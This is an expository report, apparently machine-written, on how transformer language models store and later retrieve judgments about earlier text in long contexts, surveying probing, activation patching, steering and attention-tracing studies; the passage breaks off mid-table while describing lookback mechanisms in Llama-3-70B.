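# Where a language model stores its judgments about earlier text in a long context

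## What a language model can keep about text it has already read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a long list of numbers for each one. Researchers can often tell from these numbers whether a sentence is true, whether a request is harmful, or whether one instruction contradicts another. In this report, a *judgment* is an internal signal of this kind, indicating that earlier text has some property.

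It is less clear when a model forms a judgment and where it stores that judgment. Suppose a model reads a long travel guide that contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", ending at token 500. At token 5,000, after more of the guide, a user asks whether it named the right capital. The model may have marked the sentence as false while reading it and retrieved that mark 4,500 tokens later. Or it may have kept only what the guide claimed and checked the claim when the user asked. The reply would be the same, but a safety monitor that reads internal states would have to look in a different place in each case.

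### Positions, layers and attention

Each token occupies one *position* in the text. At every position the model holds a list of numbers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer of the network then reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

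$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP transforms each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Each layer adds to the stream, and its contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An attention layer consists of many *heads* that run in parallel. From the stream at each position, a head computes three shorter lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The key determines which queries will match the position, and the value is the content that a match delivers. At position $t$ the head computes

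$$o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)} .$$

The head compares the query at $t$ with the key of every position up to and including $t$, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. The $d$ is the length of a key and only keeps the scores in a sensible range. The sum stops at $t$, so no position can use anything that comes after it.

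This arithmetic limits the use of a judgment made long ago in two ways. First, positions compete for attention weight. If the other 4,999 positions all score zero against the question's query, position 500 needs a score of about 8.5 to receive half of one head's attention, so a stored judgment is of little use without a key that scores highly against the query. Second, a head in layer 20 can read only what earlier positions held on entering layer 20. If, at position 500, the model doesn't finish working out that the sentence is false until layer 30, later positions can read that result only from layer 31 onwards.

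### Why the cache can grow but not change

To produce each new token, an attention head needs only the newest query, but it needs the keys and values of every position so far. Software therefore stores the old keys and values in a *key-value cache* and reuses them, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. The model fills the cache while processing the prompt, then appends one entry per token while it generates (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, *Cartridges*, 2025). In a standard transformer, earlier text affects a new position only through this cache.

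Later text does not change entries already in the cache. Before the first layer, the stream at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Suppose the streams entering a layer at positions 1 to 500 depend only on tokens 1 to 500. Attention at these positions uses no later positions, and the MLP uses only its own position, so the streams leaving the layer also depend only on those tokens. The same is therefore true at every layer, including for the keys and values computed there. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) gives this argument and tests it on two 8-billion-parameter models. Across 700 questions, the outputs from a precomputed cache matched those from the same text placed in the prompt.

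A judgment can therefore exist only at or after the position where the deciding evidence appears. Up to token 499, the guide has said "The capital of Australia is", which is not yet false. Once "Sydney" appears at token 500, a model that knows the capital has enough information to judge the claim false. If the guide instead says at token 500 that a museum opens on Mondays and at token 3,000 that it closes on Mondays, no state at position 500 can register the contradiction. The model can represent the conflict from token 3,000 onward, and later positions can give the newer signal more weight, but the entry at position 500 does not change.

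The restriction seems to hurt performance in practice. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested popular models by giving them the whole prompt twice, which lets every token in the second copy draw on every token in the first. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none.

The rule describes how the model itself operates, but an engineer with access to the cache can break it. Pustovit made a model write more defensive code by adding numbers to the cached values of a neutral prompt. Adding numbers to the keys as well quickly ruined the output. The rule also doesn't hold for some architectures. In models with bidirectional attention, including some text-diffusion models, each token attends to tokens both before and after it, so a new token changes the keys and values at all positions, as *Esoteric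 Language Models* (2025) points out.

Hybrid models, which include several strong recent ones, are a more awkward case. *PrefixChain* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.8-27B, which has three layers of "linear attention" for every ordinary attention layer, and lists Kimi K3 as similar. A linear-attention layer keeps a single running summary of fixed size and overwrites it at each token. Earlier positions have no separately addressable values in this summary, according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026). The ordinary attention layers of a hybrid still hold fixed entries for position 500, but later text can revise the linear-attention summary, and a judgment stored there would have no position of its own.

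### What each view predicts for token 500

There are three broad interpretations of the evidence about what happens between the false sentence and the question. The same one need not apply to every case, since a model could treat falsehood one way and harmful requests another.

On the *recording view*, the model writes a judgment into its hidden states while reading and looks it up later. On the *on-demand view*, the model keeps facts, and pointers that let later positions find them, and forms the judgment only when later text requires it. On the *local view*, a judgment is active only at positions where it matters, and attention fetches it again when needed.

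| | Token 500 ("Sydney") | Neutral tokens, 501 to 4,999 | The question at token 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording view | A falsehood signal forms, although nobody has asked | The entry at 500 persists in the cache; some later positions may carry a copy | Heads attend to the stored judgment and copy it |
| On-demand view | The states tie "Australia", "capital" and "Sydney" together, with no verdict that anything later consults | No verdict anywhere | Heads retrieve "Sydney", the model compares it with what it knows, and the verdict appears for the first time |
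| Local view | A falsehood signal is active if it helps to predict what comes next | The signal fades, because hotels and trains do not depend on it | Attention brings the signal back and it becomes active again |

The recording and local views largely agree about token 500 and the question, but they differ on the tokens in between. Under the recording view, a flag such as "this guide contains an error" could still be visible at token 3,000. The local view rules that out, even for a model that would answer the question perfectly.

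The recording and on-demand views disagree about what the model uses to answer a later question about the text. If researchers could change only the falsehood signal at token 500 and leave the name of the city alone, the two views would predict different results. If the model recorded a judgment and looks it up, its answer should flip. If it works out the judgment on demand, its answer should change only if the stored city is changed from Sydney to Canberra. Nobody can separate the falsehood signal from the city that cleanly, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

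### Three grades of evidence

"The model stores a judgment at token 500" can mean three things of increasing strength. The judgment may be *decodable*, meaning that an observer with access to the state at that position can tell from it that the sentence was false. It may be *causal*, meaning that changing the state there changes the answer. Or it may be *in use*, meaning that the model, without intervention, takes the judgment from that position to answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They separate information that a network merely represents from information its computation uses, and note that showing a component has an effect does not establish what the component does.

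A **probe** is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To build one for falsehood, a researcher runs the model on many sentences labelled true or false, saves the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w\cdot h+b$ separates the two groups. This linear probe gives a *truth direction* in the space of hidden states, along which true and false statements separate. If the probe also works on new sentences, the state contains information about truth, which meets the decodable grade. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use that information.

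Even saying that a state "contains information about truth" can be too strong, because the probe may be computing the judgment itself. Suppose the on-demand view is right and the state at token 500 encodes only that the guide paired Australia with Sydney. A flexible probe trained on enough countries could learn which pairs are correct and output "false", and its designer would wrongly attribute that judgment to the model. A linear probe is less able to do this because it can only add up weighted numbers, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. A standard check is to train the same probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise.

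A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with falsehood. "Sydney" is a more famous city than Canberra and perhaps a less expected word at the end of that sentence, so a detector of fame or surprise could be mistaken for a detector of falsehood on a test set full of capitals. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of the task. Random labels do not reveal this problem, because the correlation is real, but testing on new topics and new sentence forms sometimes does.

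A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the states at the objects' positions, yet swapping those states flipped the prediction. In the final layer, probes read the count from the same positions with high accuracy, but swapping the states no longer affected the prediction. Language models may behave differently, but there is no general reason to assume that a probe's success or failure shows whether a state affects the output.

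**Activation patching** tests whether a hidden state has a causal effect on the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two versions of the guide, one with "Sydney" and one with "Canberra", and copies the hidden state at token 500 from the Canberra run into the Sydney run. The researcher then lets the computation continue and measures how much the answer changes. If the model now says the Sydney guide is correct, something at that position influences the answer.

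It is unclear what that something is, because the copied state carries the city's name as well as any judgment about it, and all three views predict a flip. One could instead keep the sentence fixed and vary its truth, for example by opening one version with the premise that Australia has moved its capital to Sydney. Copying the state at token 500 from that version into the ordinary one would not change the city's name. If the answer flipped, that would favour the view that the model recorded a judgment, though the state might also have carried the premise.

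The more common solution is to copy only part of the state, such as its component along a truth direction, but this has its own problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a direction can combine two unrelated directions. The state differs between the two texts along the first, which affects nothing downstream, but is normally the same along the second, which could change the output. Patching along the combined direction turns the difference along the first into a change along the second, so the answer changes by a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

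In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway reading, and they propose comparing every partial swap with a swap of the whole state. A whole-state swap involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In one small model, a direction trained for a large effect on a movie-review task moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Inside networks, they also found learned directions that had effects at sites where whole-state swaps had no significant effect. Training the directions to match the network's own effect, rather than to maximize their effect, removed most of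 the excess. So if a trained truth direction at token 500 flips the answer but a whole-state swap there has no effect, the flip is poor evidence of what the model does without intervention.

**Steering** also provides evidence of the causal grade. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state, for example the average state on false sentences minus the average on true ones. If the model then rejects a true sentence, the direction can influence its verdicts. But the model may never produce such a signal at that position or strength on its own. Deleting the direction comes closer to testing whether the model depends on it. If deletion has no effect, however, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the same information may be stored elsewhere. Hu and colleagues also point to evidence that later components partly compensate when researchers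 disable attention heads.

Showing that a model uses a judgment requires a combination of methods. *Path patching* replaces only what passes along one connection, such as what particular attention heads at the question read from position 500. The claim is well supported if the replacement comes from a real run of the model, the effect runs through heads that attend to position 500 even without the intervention, and the experiment separates the judgment from the facts it is based on. Attention weights alone are not enough, because they correlate only weakly with causal importance.

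### What "belief" means here

Researchers often describe a truth signal as what the model "believes". Here the word means little more than an internal signal that marks a claim as true or false and affects what the model writes. It doesn't imply that the model has experiences. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) mentions four criteria from earlier work for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A successful probe is mainly evidence of accuracy. Coherence requires the signal to be consistent across related claims, so a model that marks "Sydney is the capital" as false should not also mark "Sydney is not the capital" as false. Uniformity requires the signal to work the same way across subjects. To show use, researchers need causal evidence that the signal affects what the model writes.

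A model's own judgment also differs from its representation of what someone else thinks. Prakash and colleagues study short stories in which two characters fill containers, sometimes without seeing each other, and ask the model what one of them believes a container holds. To answer, the model has to track the character's information, which may be out of date or missing. If the travel guide had said "Maria thought that the capital of Australia was Sydney", the sentence could be true even though the claim inside it is false. A state at token 500 might then carry Maria's opinion, the model's assessment of that opinion, or both, and we couldn't be sure which of them a probe trained only on plain assertions was reading.

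## The view that the model records a judgment while reading

On the recording view, a model that reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" at token 500 marks the sentence as false there, long before a user asks about it. Training never directly requires this, because the token after "Sydney" is probably a period whether or not the claim is true. Anyone who holds this view must therefore explain why a model would work out whether a sentence is true when the answer barely affects the next word.

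### Why training could reward an early judgment

At every position, training computes a *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of these losses. Because the prediction at token 5,000 can draw on the hidden state at token 500, a better state at 500 can reduce the loss at 5,000. With $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $h_i$ for a hidden state at position $i$, the training signal that reaches $h_i$ is

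$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i}+\sum_{j>i}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i}.$$

The term with $\ell_i$ rewards whatever helps predict the next token, while the sum rewards anything that later positions can use, even if it doesn't help predict the next token.

Training on the summed loss encourages a model to compute information at earlier positions for use at later ones, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call *pre-caching* in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Under a simpler explanation, *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful at later positions. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradient from each position's loss to the hidden states of earlier positions. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but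 its training doesn't reward computing information there for later use.

The first experiment used a made-up task that rewards preparation. Each position receives a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$ the model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it only has to repeat $x_n$. A two-layer transformer learned to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as it read $x_n$, even at $p=0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need the value. At that setting its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

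Transformers can pre-cache, but it mattered much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of having a context. The gap between the ordinary and myopic models widened with size in a second set of models, but the largest of these had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for a judgment to become useful much later.

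In a side experiment relevant to neutral tokens, Wu and colleagues padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten. The ordinary model then multiplied them correctly 99% of the time. The myopic model did so 5% of the time, down from 39% with padding only to a length of five. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so the ordinary model probably used those positions for computation that it needed later.

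A follow-up by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones. It also offers an explanation, *circuit sharing*, that complicates the recording view. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't. A model that learned to recognize falsehoods because this helps predict quizzes and fact-checks might produce a falsehood signal at token 500 simply because the same weights run there.

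A model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also represents some squares that have no bearing on which moves are legal next. Immediate prediction made no detectable contribution to these representations, pre-caching made a small one, and sharing contributed about three times as much as pre-caching. If representations of truth arise the same way, a probe could find a falsehood signal at token 500 that the model did not compute for later use, although a later position might still read it.

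Rofin and colleagues could not replay the training of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model, so they removed its features one at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next-token prediction. The features with the most lopsided ratios between these effects, in either direction, were disproportionately about code and other formal text. The features that most affected later predictions were also less useful than others for guessing the tokens a few places ahead, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation of how those tokens can be guessed. This is weaker evidence about judgments on earlier text, because such judgments need not help predict the next few tokens.

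### A toy model in which marking falsehood pays

Pre-caching explains why a model might prepare something early, but not why it would prepare a judgment of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that this judgment helps the model predict later text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that has recognized the first claim as false can better predict the next one.

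Their evidence that text has this property is weak. Annotators marked 2.1% of event mentions in about 2,900 news articles as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the talks in "The talks did not take place" count as a false event even if the sentence is true.

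The toy model takes the pattern for granted and asks what follows. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Australia Canberra". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that knows whether the first pair was true can predict the last token better. When there are many possible attributes, knowing this lowers the loss on that token by

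$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit if half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. In mostly accurate text the incentive is small, though it doesn't vanish.

The model itself has one attention head, a normalization step and no MLP. After training, a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$ contribute the following to any later position that attends to them:

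$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y .$$

The $e$ vectors represent tokens as inputs, and the $u$ vectors represent tokens as predictions. Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs, and the coefficients are positive. "Australia" adds a prediction of "Canberra" and subtracts itself. "Canberra" adds "Australia" and subtracts the prediction of "Canberra". If the text pairs the two, these contributions largely cancel. If it pairs Australia with Paris, nothing cancels, and the squared length of the sum is greater by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$.

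Normalization then divides the whole state by its length. The state is shorter after a true pair than after a false one, so the division leaves a stronger and more confident prediction for the next attribute after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a linear probe at the attribute can separate true pairs from false ones only with the normalization step. The model compares the attribute it predicted with the one it read, and has no built-in representation of truth.

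A version of the model that learns all its weights, trained with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, memorized the facts within 1,000 batches. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair. Small standard transformers went through the same two phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on pairs of factual sentences that were either both true or both false.

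The one-layer model can't store a judgment for later positions to read, so this result doesn't demonstrate the recording view. Its only attention layer reads the raw tokens, so the model has to compare the first pair at the second subject. With more layers, some training runs produced what the recording view describes, with the model encoding truth at the first attribute and copying it to the second subject. In other runs, the model kept the one-layer method. The same incentive can therefore lead a model either to store a judgment or to work it out where it is used.

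As expected, Llama-3-8B, a full-sized language model, gave the correct completion of a third sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to its hidden states in layer 11 raised that probability, even after false sentences. The experiment added the direction to all of the layer's states at once, so it can't show which position the model reads. Ravfogel and colleagues regard the toy model as a proof of concept and think real language models are unlikely to use the same mechanism.

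### Sentiment stored at commas and periods

The earliest direct evidence for recording in trained language models concerns sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to continue a sentence such as "John feels very". Some of its heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John, rather than to "loves" or "hates".

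Tigges and colleagues used patching to test whether the commas mattered. They replaced the values that attention reads from one story with those from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping the attention weights frozen. Without the freeze, attention heads could have shifted away from an altered comma, which would have made the comma look unimportant. Changing the whole phrase, including the comma, reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 75%. Changing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and changing only the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%.

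They then put irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference and divided the effect of changing the periods by the effect of changing the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no intervening tokens, 0.63 with 10, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. We would expect this rise if the model records a judgment while reading, since a summary should become more useful as the original words get further away. But the ratio can also rise because changing the phrases has less effect, and 22 tokens is only a sentence or two.

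Patching everything the model stores at a comma also can't separate a judgment from the facts behind it, because the comma might simply hold "John loves parties". Tigges and colleagues handled this better in a test on real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. They deleted only the component of the hidden states along a sentiment direction. Doing this at every token lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, and doing it only at commas lowered it by 18. Deleting random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one point.

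The words "Review Sentiment:" came after the review, so the states at the commas could not depend on that request, but the model still used the sentiment stored there. This is good evidence that the model records sentiment without being asked about it. The result may not carry over to falsehood. The tone of a review helps to predict its next words, so predicting those words would leave a sentiment signal at the commas anyway. The falsity of one line about Australia helps much less to predict what the next paragraph says about hotels.

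### What punctuation holds

Later work confirms that punctuation can hold a lot of information, but most of this work measures stored content rather than judgments. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of each model they studied to rebuild the preceding text from the hidden states of a single token. Across several sizes of the OPT, Phi and Llama models, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst.

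Deleting punctuation from the prompt lowered the scores of four models by about one point on a general knowledge test and by three to five points on BABILong, a test that scatters facts through up to 4,000 tokens. Deletion also makes the text harder to read, which could explain some of the loss. To limit this effect, Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the words and punctuation marks it classified as safe to drop, and scores still fell.

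In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decoder to write out a sentence from the hidden state at the period that follows it, using seven open models. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was right every time, at every layer they tried. For sentences with several clauses, it usually reproduced more than half word for word. So the hidden state at a period can encode who helped whom, and not just which words occurred.

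That finding is consistent with both the recording view and the on-demand view. If a period preserves "The capital of Australia is Sydney" word for word, a later position can judge the claim from that copy without any stored judgment. The decoder was also a new network, so its success does not establish that the language model itself extracts information from periods in this way.

There is some evidence that models record a judgment while reading. *SepLLM* (2024), a method for saving memory, keeps the cache entries of separators in place of those of the segments they close, because separators draw far more attention than their meaning would suggest. With Llama-3-8B, it cut the key-value cache by more than half on a set of grade-school math problems, with comparable performance. A model that can do without much of the original text must be getting something from the entries that remain, though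 again this could be the text's content rather than a judgment about it.

However, models vary widely in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then set to zero the hidden states of either all periods and question marks or all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma.

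Even the GPT-2 result is weaker support for recording than it appears. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient, but it comes at the end of the question, where the model could also hold an answer worked out only when asked. The periods after the facts were necessary only in the first five layers and were not sufficient there. Zeroing is also an imprecise test, because all-zero states never occur in normal use. Still, Chauhan and colleagues give good reason not to treat storage at punctuation as a general rule.

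The two kinds of storage appear together in logic problems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models prompts that state whether A and B are true, define C as a formula of A and B, and end with "C is". They then changed one fact in the prompt and restored hidden states from a correct run, one position at a time. Restoring the state at the changed fact mattered most in the early layers, at the last token of the formula in the middle layers, and at the last token of the query in the late layers.

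The position that closes the formula comes before "C is", so something relevant to the answer was available there before the query arrived. It could be the value of C, which would be a recorded result, or only the values of A and B. Chen and colleagues also found that the tokens stating the facts still affected the answer in the middle layers and, in two-step problems, in the late layers as well. The models therefore used both the information gathered at the boundaries and the tokens stating the facts.

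### "Correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Patching can show that a position matters without explaining why a head attends to it. The reason is important for the recording view because later positions have to find the stored judgment. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a method for studying why heads attend to particular positions and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

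The method begins with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few *features*. A feature is a direction that researchers can often label by looking at the texts that activate it. If the states at the query and key positions are both sums of features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score}(q,k)=\sum_{i,j}a_i(q)\,a_j(k)\;f_i^{\top}W_{QK}f_j+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

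Here $a_i(q)$ is the strength of feature $f_i$ at the query position, $a_j(k)$ is the strength of $f_j$ at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. In this method, called *query-key attribution*, the largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. A second calculation estimates how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head.

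One of the prompts asks in what year World War II ended, offers 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C, and stops just before the answer letter. Haiku completes it with "B". Anthropic's earlier tracing method had shown that the letter came from option B but not how the model chose that option. Query-key attribution showed that the tokens of the 1945 option carried "correct answer" features, and that a small group of heads at the end of the prompt attended to them. Part of this attention came from features indicating that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. The rest came from a constant bias in the query, which suggests that these heads favor correct answers whatever the prompt asks for.

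To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" features on the key side, where they affect which option the heads attend to. Suppressing the features on option B and adding them to option A moved the answer toward A, and adding them to option C moved it toward C, even though the years in the text stayed the same. This is close to the ideal experiment for the travel guide example, which would flip the verdict at token 500 without changing the city's name.

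It is also the clearest case so far of a judgment that meets the recording view's requirements. The signal exists at the option before the model has to answer. Later heads attend to it without any intervention, and changing it changes the reply. The judgment makes the right option easy for the heads to find, and they then retrieve its letter. The steering covered everything from one option's content to the start of the next option's content, so it does not tie the signal to a single token.

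The origin of the signal is less clear. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" signal arises where features for 1945 as the end of the war combine with features from the question about the end of the war. The inputs from other positions passed mostly through *error nodes*, which stand for the part of a hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues showed how Haiku uses the judgment, but because of these error nodes they could not trace the computation back far enough to show how Haiku reaches it.

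### Heads that check whether a claim fits

A second set of prompts more closely resembles the false sentence in the guide. When Haiku must answer yes or no to whether the color of a banana is yellow, it answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling that bananas are yellow and comparing that with the word in the prompt.

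They worked backwards from the reply:

1. "Yes" depended on "correct answer" features, and "No" on features for false statements about equalities.
2. These depended in turn on a feature for plausible properties of things in the yellow prompt, and on one for discordant statements in the red prompt.
3. Both of those drew on much the same features at the word "banana", but different attention heads carried the information.

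The result therefore depended on which heads attended to "banana". *Concordance heads* at the color word attend to "banana" when the two fit together, and *discordance heads* attend to it when they clash. In the formula above, pairing yellow with banana raises the score of the concordance heads and lowers the score of the discordance heads, while pairing red with banana does the opposite. The heads that attend then turn the information at "banana" into a signal that the property is plausible or that the statement is discordant.

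In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' queries only. The concordance heads stopped attending to "banana", the discordance heads started attending to it, and the model's answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads was enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention, perhaps because several heads check different aspects of a claim and one mismatch is enough to reject it.

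The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of five matched the 5 and conflicted with the 6. There was also no clear sign here that the model first added the numbers and then compared the sum with 23.

Similar heads exist in smaller open models. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes "consistency heads" in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, which attend strongly when the result of a calculation and the final answer match or fail to match. All the models had trouble detecting errors when the same wrong number appeared in both places, and patching a few of these heads improved detection. This suggests that the heads normally check whether two parts of a text agree rather than whether either is right.

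This check matters for the recording view because it happens at the color word, which completes the claim about the banana just as "Sydney" completes the claim about Australia at token 500. Haiku compared the two parts of the claim there, while reading, and its reply depended on the result. A single attention step can make this comparison, so a model could check every claim in a long guide unprompted with little extra computation.

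The Haiku prompts differ from the guide because they set the task first. The banana prompt opened with the instruction to answer yes or no, and the war question came before its three options, so when the model reached "yellow" or "1945", it could already tell that it would have to assess what it was reading. A "correct answer" feature on "1945" would also make no sense without a question, whereas "Sydney" is wrong whether or not anyone asks. These results therefore don't show what happens when the question comes after the claim.

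The prompts were also only a few dozen tokens long. The heads that found the correct option had to pick it out from two others, while heads looking for a mark at token 500 would have to pick it out from thousands of positions, some of which might carry similar marks for other claims. In the sentiment experiments, the question does come last, but only a sentence or two after the relevant text, and the model has other reasons to track sentiment. None of these experiments traced a judgment over a distance close to the 4,500 tokens between the guide's mistake and the user's question.

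## The view that the model keeps facts and works out the judgment when asked

According to the on-demand view, a model that reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" at token 500 stores the claim where later positions can access it, and works out whether it is true only if something later depends on the answer. The main argument for this view is that it avoids unnecessary computation. A guide of 5,000 tokens might contain 300 claims, and a user could ask whether any of them is true, out of date or in conflict with another. A model that prepared all these answers while reading would never use most of them.

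Prakash and colleagues, whose work on characters' beliefs is the best evidence for this view, make a similar argument about stories. Because a model processes text "with no foreknowledge of what might come next", storing useful information next to something that identifies it would be better than resolving every possible question in advance. They did not study whether models judge claims to be true, but they traced how a model finds and combines facts once a question arrives, which is what the on-demand view requires.

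### Addresses, pointers and payloads

Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a *lookback*. It has four parts:

- The *source reference* is information that identifies something in the text, such as "the first character".
- The *payload* is the information that the model will need later.
- The *address* is a copy of the source reference, stored at the same position as the payload.
- The *pointer* is another copy of the source reference, at the later position that needs the payload.

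An attention head connects the two copies. The pointer shapes the query at the later position and the address shapes the key at the earlier one, so query and key match strongly and the head copies the payload from the earlier position's value. A library call number works similarly. The same number appears in the catalogue entry and on the book's spine, so a reader can fetch the book without knowing what is in it.

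### One story, traced through Llama-3-70B

Prakash and colleagues tested for lookbacks with CausalToM, their set of two-character stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and according to the prompt, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. The correct answer is "beer" if the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" if it is what he believes the cup contains.

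Prakash and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, which all answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. Many smaller models could not do the task. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers copied hidden states from one story of a pair into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how often the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted.

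They propose that the model gives every character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first", while Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second". A question about Bob's bottle then involves these steps:

1. While reading the story, the model copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer". There they form an address, and the payload next to them is the ID of the drink.
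2. When the question arrives, the IDs of Bob and the bottle move to the last token of the prompt and form a pointer. It matches the address at "beer", and attention brings back the ID "first drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
3. The ID "first drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches a copy of the same ID at "beer", and attention brings back the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the patching experiments placed these items as follows:

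| Item | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of the character and container (source reference) | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Address, with the drink's ID as payload | The drink | 33–38 |
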